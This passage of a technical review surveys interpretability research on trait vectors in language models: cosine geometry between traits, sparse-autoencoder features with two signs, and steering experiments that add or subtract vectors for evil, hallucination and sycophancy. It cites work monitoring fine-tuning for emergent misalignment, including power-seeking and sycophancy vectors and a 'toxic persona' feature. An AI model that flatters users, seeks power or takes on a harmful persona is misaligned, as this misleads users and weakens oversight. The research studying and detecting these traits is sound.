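In a smaller study that covers more models, *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven trait vectors from each of four open models to monitor the models during fine-tuning. Four of the traits are desirable: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. The other three are sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence, though confidence is presumably undesirable only in excess. For each trait, they gave the model some system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) encouraging the trait and others discouraging it. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything.

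The table gives the average cosine similarities between these vectors.

| Model | Among desirable traits | Among undesirable traits | Between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 |

In all four models, desirable traits tend to point the same way and away from undesirable ones. The pattern is strongest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen, whose undesirable traits hardly cluster. Since Qwen 2.5-7B is also the only model that Geng and colleagues studied, their map may differ in other models.

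Even the most opposed traits are far from exactly opposite, which would put their directions 180 degrees apart. A cosine of −0.45 is an angle of 117 degrees, and the most opposed pair in any of the four models, at −0.66, was about 130 degrees apart. In Gemma, subtracting one unit of a typical undesirable trait's direction would move the activation 0.45 units along a typical desirable trait's direction, but most of the movement would be in other directions.

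These angles suggest which subtractions will have side effects. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under some assumptions about the model, that suppressing one trait while keeping another is easiest when their vectors are perpendicular or opposed, and gets harder as they come closer to pointing the same way. If those assumptions hold, subtracting sycophancy should usually leave honesty unchanged, but subtracting helpfulness is more likely to reduce harmlessness too.

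Part of the opposition that Nghiem and colleagues measured may come from their prompts. One of the prompts against power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the power-seeking vector points away from corrigibility, while the corrigibility vector points towards it. Two traits can look fairly opposed just because they share a prompt. For example, suppose that power-seeking, corrigible and incorrigible prompts produced three unrelated activations, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The power-seeking vector would be (1, −1, 0) and the corrigibility vector (0, 1, −1), and their cosine would be −0.5.

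Overlap between traits is not always contamination, though. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracted one vector for each of the Big Five, psychology's standard personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some of the vectors were correlated, including those for agreeableness and openness. Forcing all five to be perpendicular made steering much less effective, so the researchers only separated pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

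### Opposition by construction

The vector from cruel to kind is the average activation for kind text minus the average for cruel text, and the vector from kind to cruel is the same subtraction in reverse. The cosine between them is therefore exactly −1, whether or not the model treats kindness and cruelty as opposites. The same would be true of vectors computed from unrelated kinds of text, such as recipes and weather reports.

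The high Mantel correlation doesn't show whether a trait and its opposite are two ends of one direction, because each of the 385 vectors is a difference between two poles. If someone swapped the ends of a scale, its row would change sign in both the human table and the model's table, and the agreement between them would barely change. Geng and colleagues found that separate scales are related in the model the way people expect. For example, the line from cruel to kind lies fairly close to the line from cold to warm. But this could also happen if kindness and cruelty were separate features, each of which can only be present or absent.

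Suppose a model represents kindness by adding (1, 0) to its activations and cruelty by adding (0, 1). The pole-difference vector, kindness minus cruelty, is (1, −1). A researcher who measured only that vector would find a single line with kindness at one end and cruelty at the other. Subtracting it would add cruelty, but subtracting the kindness feature, (1, 0), would only remove kindness or push the activations to values the model had never produced.

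A difference vector also exists when the two groups of activations overlap heavily. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) measures how much of the variation along the line between two poles comes from the gap between them:

share = (d² / 4) / (d² / 4 + w)

Here d is the distance between the two averages and w is the variance within the poles along the same line. If d is 4 and w is 4, the share is 50%, so half of the variance along the "kindness" line comes from differences among replies at the same pole.

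In the same work, amplifying activations along this line made both poles easier to read in 38 of 60 held-out fits. A conceptor, a matrix that can keep several directions instead of one, did so in 56. A single line is often enough to separate two poles, but it probably leaves out part of the difference between them. The tests used a fixed readout, so they don't show whether the model's replies would have changed.

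### Measuring each pole separately

A better test would compare each pole with a neutral baseline. Researchers would collect kind, cruel and neutral replies to the same questions, compute one vector from neutral to kind and another from neutral to cruel, and measure the angle between them. The subtraction does not guarantee that these two vectors are opposites. Shafran and Geva computed vectors from neutral text this way, but only for one side of each concept.

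The result would still need careful interpretation, because it depends on the average for neutral replies. In the earlier worked example, kind replies averaged (5, 3, 1) and cruel ones (5, −1, 2). If neutral replies average (5, 1, 1.5), the midpoint, then the vectors from neutral to kind and from neutral to cruel are exact opposites. If neutral replies instead average (2, 1, 1.5), the vectors are (3, 2, −0.5) and (3, −2, 0.5), and their cosine is +0.36, even though the difference between kind and cruel hasn't changed.

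Only the first number has changed. It might represent emotion, which kind and cruel replies both have and neutral ones lack. Subtracting the cruelty vector from the neutral average gives (−1, 3, 1), which matches the kind average on the last two numbers but misses it by 6 on the first. In this example, the subtraction would reverse the trait but fail to reproduce what kind and cruel replies have in common. A reply might be considerate in content but emotionally flat.

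To fix this by removing the part that the two vectors share, researchers would have to estimate that part from other data, such as many other traits measured against the same baseline. Using only the two vectors would recreate the original problem. Subtracting their average from each leaves (0, 2, −0.5) and (0, −2, 0.5), which are exact opposites, and the same would happen with any two vectors.

No published study seems to have run this test on the two poles of a character trait. The one that looks closest is *PERSONA*, in which Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate vector for each of the ten Big Five poles, such as outgoing and solitary. They report strong negative cosines between opposing poles and take this to confirm that the poles are antithetical. But their baseline wasn't neutral. In the example they print, for the trait "consistent", the contrasting prompt asks for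 "innovative and novel approaches", which more or less describes the opposite pole, "inventive". If the other prompts are similar, the two vectors in each pair come from nearly the same subtraction done in opposite orders, and their cosine would be strongly negative whether or not the poles are opposites in the model.

The cosines between poles of different dimensions are more informative. Calm and dependable had a cosine of 0.75, and outgoing and careless had 0.64. Calm and careless had −0.71, although the opposite of calm in the Big Five is nervous. Feng and colleagues attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text. Some also fit the split between desirable and undesirable traits, since a good assistant is both calm and dependable. The paper describes the vectors as approximately orthogonal, which is hard to reconcile with these values because a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of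 only 41 degrees.

The prompts in *PERSONA* come from a widely used pipeline that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A language model writes the instructions for and against each trait. Researchers describe the pipeline's baseline differently. Geng and colleagues say that it contrasts a trait with a neutral state, while *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which applied the pipeline to 240 traits, describes the baseline prompts as discouraging the trait. An instruction to avoid cruelty could produce anything from a neutral reply to a very kind one. Reading the prompts is probably the best first step in finding out what lies on the negative side of such a vector.

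Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) come closer to using a common baseline in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, but they compare different traits instead of two poles of one trait. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait. They ran every copy on 50 neutral prompts and measured how its average activation had shifted from the original model's. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84. Much of this similarity came from a component shared by all the shifts, which made up about half the length of each one and presumably reflects fine-tuning in general.

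After removing the shared movement, Hunter and colleagues compared random pairs of traits with pairs that appeared to be opposites in an analysis of the models' behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The behavioural opposites were no more opposed inside the models than the random pairs (p = 0.68). This is some evidence that traits can oppose each other in behaviour without pointing in opposite directions inside the model. It isn't strong evidence about kindness and cruelty, because caring about people and acquiring resources aren't really antonyms. The obvious next step is to fine-tune one copy of a model towards kindness and another towards cruelty, and compare how far each moves from the same starting point.

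Sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, can be similar for sentences with opposite meanings when the sentences share a topic. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing questionnaires, compares 50 statements from a Big Five test. Every pair had a positive cosine, and the lowest was 0.39. Even statements that indicate opposite ends of the same trait averaged about 0.58, presumably because a sentence about talking a lot and one about talking little are both about talking. The cosines for these pairs become negative only if the researcher multiplies one of the two vectors by −1.

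### From angles to behaviour

Even a clean result from the neutral-baseline test wouldn't show that the model uses the direction, or that moving activations along it changes behaviour. Geng and colleagues likewise call their own map structural and not causal.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how well the angles between behaviour vectors predict the effects of steering. In four open models, Raj added the vector for one of seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct, and measured the change in another. The measure was the model's probability for the matching answer in a two-choice question. Raj tested every ordered pair of behaviours at seven depths in each model, making 1,176 measurements, and kept the steering strength constant relative to the size of the activations.

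The cosine between two vectors predicted the direction of the effect only weakly. The rank correlation was 0.29 overall and between 0.21 and 0.37 in individual models. When Raj ignored the signs and tested whether more closely aligned vectors had *larger* effects on each other, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most effects were small, averaging at most 3.6 percentage points at any depth, so noise may explain some of the weakness.

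Even with better measurement, the cosine between the sycophancy and refusal vectors couldn't predict how much adding each one changes the other trait. The cosine is the same in either order, but adding sycophancy could change refusal a lot while adding refusal hardly changes sycophancy. Raj only added vectors in this experiment, so the results also don't show whether subtracting them would have reversed the effects.

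## Which learned features have an opposite on their negative side

Researchers make a trait vector by subtracting one average activation from another, so every trait vector has a negative side, but the features that a model learns in training may not. Some concepts are scales with a meaningful opposite end, some are only present or absent, and some don't lie on a straight line. A negative coefficient always moves the activation, but it produces the opposite trait only if the model represents that trait in the negative direction.

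### Scales, one-sided features and circles

Sentiment is the usual example of a two-sided scale. A film review can be glowing, scathing or anything in between, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists several studies that found a direction for sentiment. It also lists directions for political leaning, from liberal to conservative, and for the latitude of places. Moving far enough against the direction for "north" should lead to real places in the south.

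The meaning of a negative number on a two-sided scale depends on where zero is. If the places in a set of texts average 40° north and researchers use that average as zero, Cairo, at 30° north, gets a negative score. The score means only that Cairo is further south than average, not that it is in the southern hemisphere. Similarly, a negative kindness score might only mean that a reply is less kind than a chatbot's average reply, which is already fairly kind.

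The Golden Gate Bridge feature has no opposite, since a text can only mention the bridge or not mention it. Lee and colleagues point out that the feature doesn't fit the causal version of the linear representation hypothesis, which needs pairs of opposing cases. If the feature is present at a strength of 0.6, subtracting 0.6 removes it. Subtracting 2 takes it to −1.4, a value that ordinary text may never produce, and nothing in training determines what the later layers should do with it.

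Traits also differ in whether they have an opposite. The opposite of pessimism is clearly optimism. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, seems to have only an absence, because it is hard to say what a model could do beyond being accurate. Sycophancy is less clear, because a model that stops flattering people could become candid or could start insulting them.

Other features are curved. Lee and colleagues cite work that found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the middle layers of two open models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and the point directly across from Monday falls between Thursday and Friday, which is not the opposite of Monday in meaning. The point across from January is July, which is opposite in weather.

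When the days of the week lie on a circle, a fixed steering vector can't move every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a very different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. On a circle of radius 1, adding the first step to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, and the nearest day is still Thursday. Moving a day forward or back requires a rotation.

The survey has other counterexamples. Some models place numbers along a spiral, and a type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. If the distance from the centre carries the information, flipping the sign of the activation does not change that information.

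### How unrelated features can share a line

What a model stores at the negative end of a direction need not be the opposite of what it stores at the positive end. Elhage and colleagues showed this with toy models. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The features were artificial and had no meaning. Each was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1.

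In the smallest version, two features, A and B, have to share a single number h. One solution is to store them with opposite signs:

h = A − B

recovered A = ReLU(h)

recovered B = ReLU(−h)

ReLU is a standard function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The table shows what happens in three cases.

| A | B | Stored number h | Recovered A | Recovered B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
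| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network stores features A and B in opposite directions and recovers either one perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they partly cancel, and the network gets both wrong. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, both occur in only 1% of cases, and the total squared error averages about 0.003. Storing only A and always outputting the average value of B gives an error of about 0.031, roughly nine times as much. The two errors are equal when each feature is active about 57% of the time, and above that, storing both features in opposite directions does worse than dropping one.

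Without the ReLU, the recovered B in the first row would be −0.8 instead of 0, so each feature would distort the recovered value of the other whenever it was present. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the best arrangement depends on how rare and how important each feature is, and the network switches abruptly between arrangements as rarity and importance change.

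This calculation doesn't depend on what A and B mean. They only have to be useful and rarely occur together. Opposites often meet that condition, so kindness and cruelty would be good candidates for sharing a line, but so would unrelated features such as cruelty and crossword clues.

Suppose A is "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", B is "contains a recipe", and h is 0.8 for a text about the bridge. Steering by subtracting 1.5 changes h to −0.7, so the recovered A is 0 and the recovered B is 0.7. This removes the bridge but introduces a recipe. Someone who checked only whether the bridge was gone would think the steering had worked well.

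Networks with more dimensions also learned other arrangements. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important ones as two antipodal pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, no feature sits opposite another. The negative of each direction falls midway between two other features, with a cosine similarity of about 0.81 to both, so subtracting enough of one direction could activate two unrelated features at once.

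It's unclear how often language models represent two features as opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the neat shapes they found were at least partly peculiar to their toy models. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a large model has less need to make two features exact opposites. In a replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) packed 160 very rare features into 20 dimensions, and antipodal pairs gave way to an arrangement in which every feature overlapped slightly with many others. If real models are like that, the negative side of a feature's direction corresponds weakly to many other features.

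### Why dictionaries split a scale in two

Researchers can't read the features of a real model off a list, as they can in a toy model, so they usually look for them with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is the direction of a dictionary entry, and each z is a coefficient that gives the strength of that entry. Training pushes most of the coefficients to zero. In the standard designs, it also keeps the rest positive.

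*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces this restriction to the functions that compute the coefficients. One common design uses a ReLU, another sets everything below a positive threshold to zero, and a third, TopK, keeps only the k largest values and removes any negative ones. None of them can give an entry a negative coefficient. If a model represents "woman" and "man" as opposite ends of one line, the dictionary needs a separate entry for each direction, or it can represent only half of that line.

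Their alternative keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the candidates are 5, −4 and 1 and k is 2, TopK keeps 5 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. In their main illustration, they compared sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and a single entry was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models and seven probing and steering tasks, AbsTopK did better than two of the standard designs. It also matched or beat difference-of-means vectors, which need labelled examples. These results are good evidence that allowing both signs makes a better dictionary. However, the single man–woman example doesn't show how many other entries have opposites at their two ends.

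A dictionary with only positive coefficients doesn't always need two entries for one line. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) works out the best solution when the data vary along just one line. The penalty on the coefficients is proportional to their total size. If the dictionary has to reproduce the data almost exactly, that total is the sum of the distances from the starting point b to the data points, and the median makes this sum as small as possible. So everything depends on where the median lies:

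- If more than half of the data sit at the minimum value, the median is there too. All the other data are on one side of it, and one entry is enough.
- Otherwise, there are data on both sides of the median, and the best dictionary has two entries that point in exactly opposite directions.

A bridge feature that is absent from most text therefore gets one entry, and a sentiment scale gets two. Dorrell proves that two entries are always enough in this setting, even for a variable with an unusual cluster of very high values. The result fits a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025), who saw antipodal pairs among the most frequently active entries in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative coefficients, which suggests that each pair was a single variable that the standard design had split in two.

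The theory doesn't establish whether the two halves are opposites in meaning. They are split at the median, which isn't necessarily neutral. If a model's text is always somewhat formal, one entry will stand for "more formal than usual" and the other for "less formal than usual", so the second will be active on a lot of fairly formal text.

An antipodal pair can therefore arise because the network packed two unrelated features onto one line, or because the autoencoder split one variable into two entries. The angle is 180 degrees in both cases, so researchers have to look at the text that activates each side to tell which happened.

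An autoencoder can also fail to detect one of two opposite features. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy model that kept 22 features in eight dimensions. Two of the features pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and the dictionary had a single entry for both. That entry was active every time the first feature appeared, but in 500 samples it was never active when the second did, because the second would have needed a negative coefficient. Monitoring the entry would therefore not have detected the second feature.

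But steering the same entry in the negative direction could still activate the second feature. In five such pairs, steering moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the average other feature, while ablating the entry had no effect. The negative side of a dictionary entry can therefore have a specific effect even when the dictionary doesn't record it.

### What happens when researchers reverse the features

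Two studies from 2026 looked at the negative side of dictionary features in real language models. In the first, *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to describe dictionary directions in words. They added a direction to the model's activations, and the model wrote a short description of it. The descriptions agreed with reference descriptions for 52% to 81% of the directions that were new to the model, depending on the test set.

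Meng and colleagues then subtracted the directions instead. "Lessons" and "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", "recent events" became "dates and years", and "more information" became "how to do something". The reversed descriptions were related to the originals but weren't their opposites. They say this is expected because standard autoencoders don't store opposite concepts as opposite signs of one feature.

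This is weak evidence about features in general. Meng and colleagues show three pairs of features that they selected, and don't report how often reversal gives an opposite across the whole dictionary. They trained each version of the describing model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the descriptions vary between runs. The fine-tuning used only positive coefficients, so the model may describe negated directions badly. "Lessons" and "more information" also have no obvious opposites, so reversing them was unlikely to produce one. A test on features such as sentiment or formality would be more informative.

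The second study, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026), is larger and better controlled. It trained dictionaries, whose entries can take either sign, at three sites in each of two small models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Many entries used both signs. In the smaller of the two dictionary sizes, 8% to 77% of entries, depending on the site, had enough activity on both sides to measure.

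Strong activity on both sides was much rarer. Wieciech and colleagues examined the 64 most strongly activated entries at each site and counted an entry as two-sided if its weaker side peaked at least a third as high as its stronger side. They found 12 at one site, five at another, three at a third, and at most one at each of the other three, for a total of 20 to 23 out of 384, or about 6%.

Even these entries mostly don't look like scales. One of them responded on its positive side to text about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and on its negative side to text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. Another separated the ends of sentences in expository prose from the middle of dialogue. Wieciech and colleagues selected these examples without blinding and warn against treating them as evidence about two-sided entries in general.

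The researchers ran a blinded audit of 150 two-sided entries, 25 from each site. For each side of an entry, they collected 12 snippets of text that activated it. Two language models, acting as judges, described the two sides without knowing which was which and then classified the relation between them. Of the 135 entries that yielded a consensus, the judges found a coherent opposition in two, or 1.5%. They classed 64% as unrelated, almost the same as the 65% for sides that the researchers had paired at random. One of the two oppositions contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones, which is a much looser opposition than kind and cruel.

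When the researchers split the snippets from one side into two halves, the judges recognised the halves as related only 75% of the time. But both judges correctly labelled all four clear opposites that the researchers had planted, so poor judging probably doesn't explain a rate as low as 1.5%.

A more serious limitation is that many dictionary entries have no clear meaning on either side. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the entries. Meng and colleagues also found no coherent pattern in 155 of the 200 Gemma features they inspected by hand. The audit therefore shows that dictionary entries rarely have opposites that can be named, but the models may still have two-sided scales that these dictionaries fail to isolate. The audit also covered no chat-tuned models and no models above 3 billion parameters, so a large chatbot might represent character traits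 differently.

The audit also weakens the case for generalizing from the man–woman example. Wieciech and colleagues included 30 entries from an AbsTopK dictionary, and the judges classed 59% of them as unrelated. The researchers attribute this to training, which rewards an autoencoder for saving space by giving one entry to any two features that rarely occur together, whether or not people would call them opposites. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared lines for much the same reason.

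### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues also tested how each sign affects a model's output, and got a very different result. They set an entry to a strongly positive value and measured the change in the log-probability of every possible next token, then did the same with a strongly negative value. Their score is the correlation between the two sets of changes, multiplied by −1. It is 1 if every token that goes up in one case goes down in proportion in the other, and negative if both interventions push the tokens the same way.

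The average score was 0.83 over 146 entries, and it ranged from 0.52 to 0.97 across the six sites. Random directions of the same length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, so moving either way along them mostly did the same kind of damage. The power series for earlier layers would predict this difference if the dictionary entries have a steep slope and random directions a shallow one, because the changes that reverse with the sign would then outweigh those that don't only for the entries.

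A feature can have almost perfectly opposite effects on the output even though its two sides are unrelated. Adding the Parent Revolution entry makes some words more likely, and subtracting it presumably makes them less likely, but the words that replace them may be about Rupert Murdoch. If a score measures only the trait, a graph that shows it rising with positive coefficients and falling with negative ones would look the same whether the negative side held the trait's opposite or something unrelated.

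Two separate dictionary entries that point in roughly opposite directions don't necessarily work as the ends of one scale. Wieciech and colleagues took 30 such pairs from a standard dictionary and pushed the two members of each pair in turn. The scores were between −0.38 and −0.71, which means the two members mostly moved the output the same way.

### When a minus sign can mean "the opposite"

A researcher can test whether the negative of a kindness direction is cruelty by scoring kind, neutral and cruel replies along it. The neutral replies must score between the kind and cruel ones. If cruel replies score about the same as neutral ones, kindness is one-sided in that model at that layer, and subtracting the direction past neutral does not produce a particular opposite trait. The neutral replies' score also sets the zero point.

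The researcher then has to look at what else scores low. Researchers who study traits usually run the model only on text they wrote to show or avoid the trait, so they would miss it if recipes or legal notices scored lower than any cruel reply. They could check by running the model on a large and varied sample of text and reading the lowest-scoring passages. This takes little effort, and the blinded audit used the same method for dictionary entries.

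Finally, the replies have to become cruel when the coefficient is negative. A lower kindness score isn't enough, because incoherent replies and replies about recipes aren't kind either. Someone who doesn't know the coefficient's sign should rate the replies for cruelty, over the whole range of coefficients the researcher intends to use.

A difference-of-means vector from kind and cruel replies is more likely than a typical dictionary entry to have an opposite on its negative side, because it was computed partly from cruel text. But it is probably a mixture of many features that the model learned separately. Subtracting the vector would reverse the two-sided features, which may include a warm or cold tone, but could only remove the one-sided ones, which may include offering to help. The reply might then be cold and unhelpful but not cruel.

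A standard sparse autoencoder feature has to pass all of these checks before we can say it has an opposite on its negative side. For example, OpenAI researchers linked one such feature, which they called "toxic persona", to harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, but that name describes only the text that activates the feature's positive side.

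## What happens when a trait vector is added or subtracted

To find out whether a trait's opposite lies on the negative side of its vector, researchers have to subtract the vector from a model's activations and read what the model writes. Most use the method Chen and colleagues published in 2025, or a similar one. Subtraction usually weakens the trait. There is much less evidence that it brings out the opposite trait, partly because the usual scoring method can't detect opposites.

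### A steering experiment from start to finish

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, applied the method to evil, hallucination and sycophancy in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The steps for each trait are:

1. Write five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. Pair each one with the same 20 questions, which gives 100 prompts per side.
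2. Have the model answer each prompt ten times.
3. Have a judge, here OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, score every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Discard incoherent replies (below 50), along with any "encouraged" replies that don't show the trait and "discouraged" replies that do.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then compute the difference-of-means vector.
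5. Add the vector at one layer while the model answers 20 evaluation questions, ten times each. Try five coefficients and keep the one with the highest trait score, as long as coherence averages at least 70.
6. Reverse the sign of that coefficient and measure again.

This procedure tunes the coefficient for adding the trait and then reuses it for subtraction. A larger coefficient or a different layer might have suppressed the trait more, so the results may understate what subtraction can do. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) reports a finer search, but also only over positive coefficients. For each of 36 writing styles, they tried coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, kept the best combination with a coherence of at least 75, and then searched around it in steps of 0.1.

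A good experiment compares the trait vector with random vectors of the same length. Adding or subtracting any large vector can disturb a model's replies, so a change is evidence about the trait only if it is larger than the change random vectors cause.

### Results at both signs

The table gives the average trait scores that Perin and colleagues measured. For subtraction, they used system prompts that encouraged the trait.

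| Model and trait | No trait prompt | Vector added | Trait prompt | Trait prompt, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 95 | 59 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 | 62 | 98 | 79 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 92 | 54 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 70 | 13 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11 | 89 | 80 | 39 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 65 | 11 |

All 12 changes went in the expected direction. Adding the vector had a large effect on hallucination and sycophancy but a small one on evil. Subtracting it cut the scores by 18 to 38 points in Llama and by 41 to 57 points in Qwen.

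These averages can mislead because a prompt's score tends to be either very high or very low. With the hallucination vector subtracted, Qwen's score averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 28 across prompts. Subtraction probably stopped the model from making things up on some prompts but not on others, rather than making every reply slightly more accurate.

### Floor effects

Both models scored exactly 0 for evil when no prompt encouraged it. Subtracting the "evil" vector couldn't have lowered that score, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether the vector worked. Researchers usually avoid this problem, called a floor effect, by using prompts that encourage the trait.

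The prompts make the result harder to interpret. Researchers build the vector from encouraging and discouraging prompts, so subtracting it while the model has an encouraging prompt largely cancels that prompt. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used the same five pairs of system prompts to build its vectors and to test them, although the test questions were new. A lower trait score is unsurprising in such a test, even if the model doesn't treat kindness and cruelty as two ends of one scale.

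It would be better to subtract a trait that the model already has. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a judge gave the ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B 93 out of 100 for agreeableness and 91 for conscientiousness. These scores could fall a long way without any special prompt, but adding the traits could raise them by at most 7 and 9 points.

### Weaker, gone or reversed

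A drop in a trait score could mean that the trait has weakened, disappeared or reversed, though papers often describe any drop as suppression. If sycophancy weakens, the model still flatters the user, but less. If it disappears, the model gives the same opinion whatever the user believes. If it reverses, the model disagrees with users *because* of what they believe.

The suppression scores can show that a trait weakened or disappeared, but not that it reversed, because the judge's scale runs from 0 to 100. An impartial model and a contrarian one should both score roughly 0 for sycophancy, and a neutral reply and a very kind one both score 0 for evil. In Llama, subtraction only weakened the traits, since all three scores stayed above 50. In Qwen, evil and sycophancy came fairly close to disappearing, with scores of 13 and 11, compared with 0 and 4 for the model without a trait prompt.

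Perin and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have revealed a reversal. They built each vector into Llama's weights with a positive or negative sign, then compared the edited models with the unedited one on standard tests. The last two columns of the table split each effect into the part that reverses with the sign and the part that doesn't, as in the earlier power-series example.

| Test (trait edited) | Added | Ordinary model | Subtracted | Reverses | Doesn't reverse |
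|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement (evil) | 45.7 | 50.1 | 55.5 | −4.9 | +0.5 |
| Truthfulness, top answer (hallucination) | 35.0 | 37.6 | 39.2 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Truthfulness, probability on true answers (hallucination) | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Agreeing with users about language technology (sycophancy) | 97.9 | 95.3 | 92.1 | +2.9 | −0.3 |
| Agreeing about philosophy (sycophancy) | 94.4 | 91.2 | 88.2 | +3.1 | +0.2 |
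| Agreeing about politics (sycophancy) | 82.7 | 83.5 | 75.3 | +3.7 | −4.5 |

Subtracting the vector reversed most of the effect in every test except politics, where both adding and subtracting it made the model less sycophantic. Subtracting the evil vector raised the moral-judgement score 5 points above the ordinary model's, which is modest evidence that the model moved towards the opposite trait. Sycophancy scores also fell below their usual level, but the model still agreed with users most of the time.

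### Skeptics, judges and random vectors

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, measured sycophancy on a scale with no lower bound. They gave 300 questions to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. In each question, a user states an opinion on a philosophical issue and the model chooses between two answers. The score is the log-odds of the answer that matches the user's opinion, so it is positive if the model prefers to agree and negative if it prefers to disagree. They presented each question with the answers in both orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

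Kelkar and colleagues compared subtracting a purpose-built vector, made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with adding role vectors from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. A role vector is the model's average activation when it plays a role, such as a skeptic, minus its average activation as its default self. Nobody used data about sycophancy to make the role vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues did use such data to choose the coefficients. The results were as follows.

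| Condition | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| Skeptic added | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Judge added | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Devil's Advocate added | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Random vectors added, average of ten | 0.86 | 2.24 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. No average fell below zero, so sycophancy weakened but did not reverse. With the purpose-built vector subtracted, Gemma agreed with users 51% of the time, down from 60%, which is close to neutral. An impartial model might agree about half the time, but so would a model that steering had broken.

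Random vectors barely changed the score in Gemma. In Qwen, random vectors with the same coefficient as the purpose-built vector lowered the score by 1.10 on average, more than half of the purpose-built vector's 1.97 reduction. Much of the purpose-built vector's effect in Qwen could therefore come from general disturbance, which tends to pull a strong preference towards zero whatever the vector represents.

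Kelkar and colleagues also gave the steered Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones to check whether it had become contrarian. With the Skeptic or Judge vector, it still got the facts right on all 16. A model that disagreed for the sake of disagreeing should have rejected some of the true claims, though the test was small and another AI model graded the answers.

Adding agreeable roles didn't have the opposite effect to adding critical ones. In Gemma, Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator changed the score by an average of only +0.03, compared with −0.60 for the three critical roles. Qwen was a poor test because it already agreed with users 84% of the time. Two other critical roles needed opposite signs in the two models.

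Steering with the role vectors could reduce sycophancy, even though each was nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. Measuring only the angles could have missed this effect. Steering did not show that the model uses any of these directions when it flatters people normally, and several nearly perpendicular vectors can't all be the single sycophancy direction.

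### How far the coefficient can go

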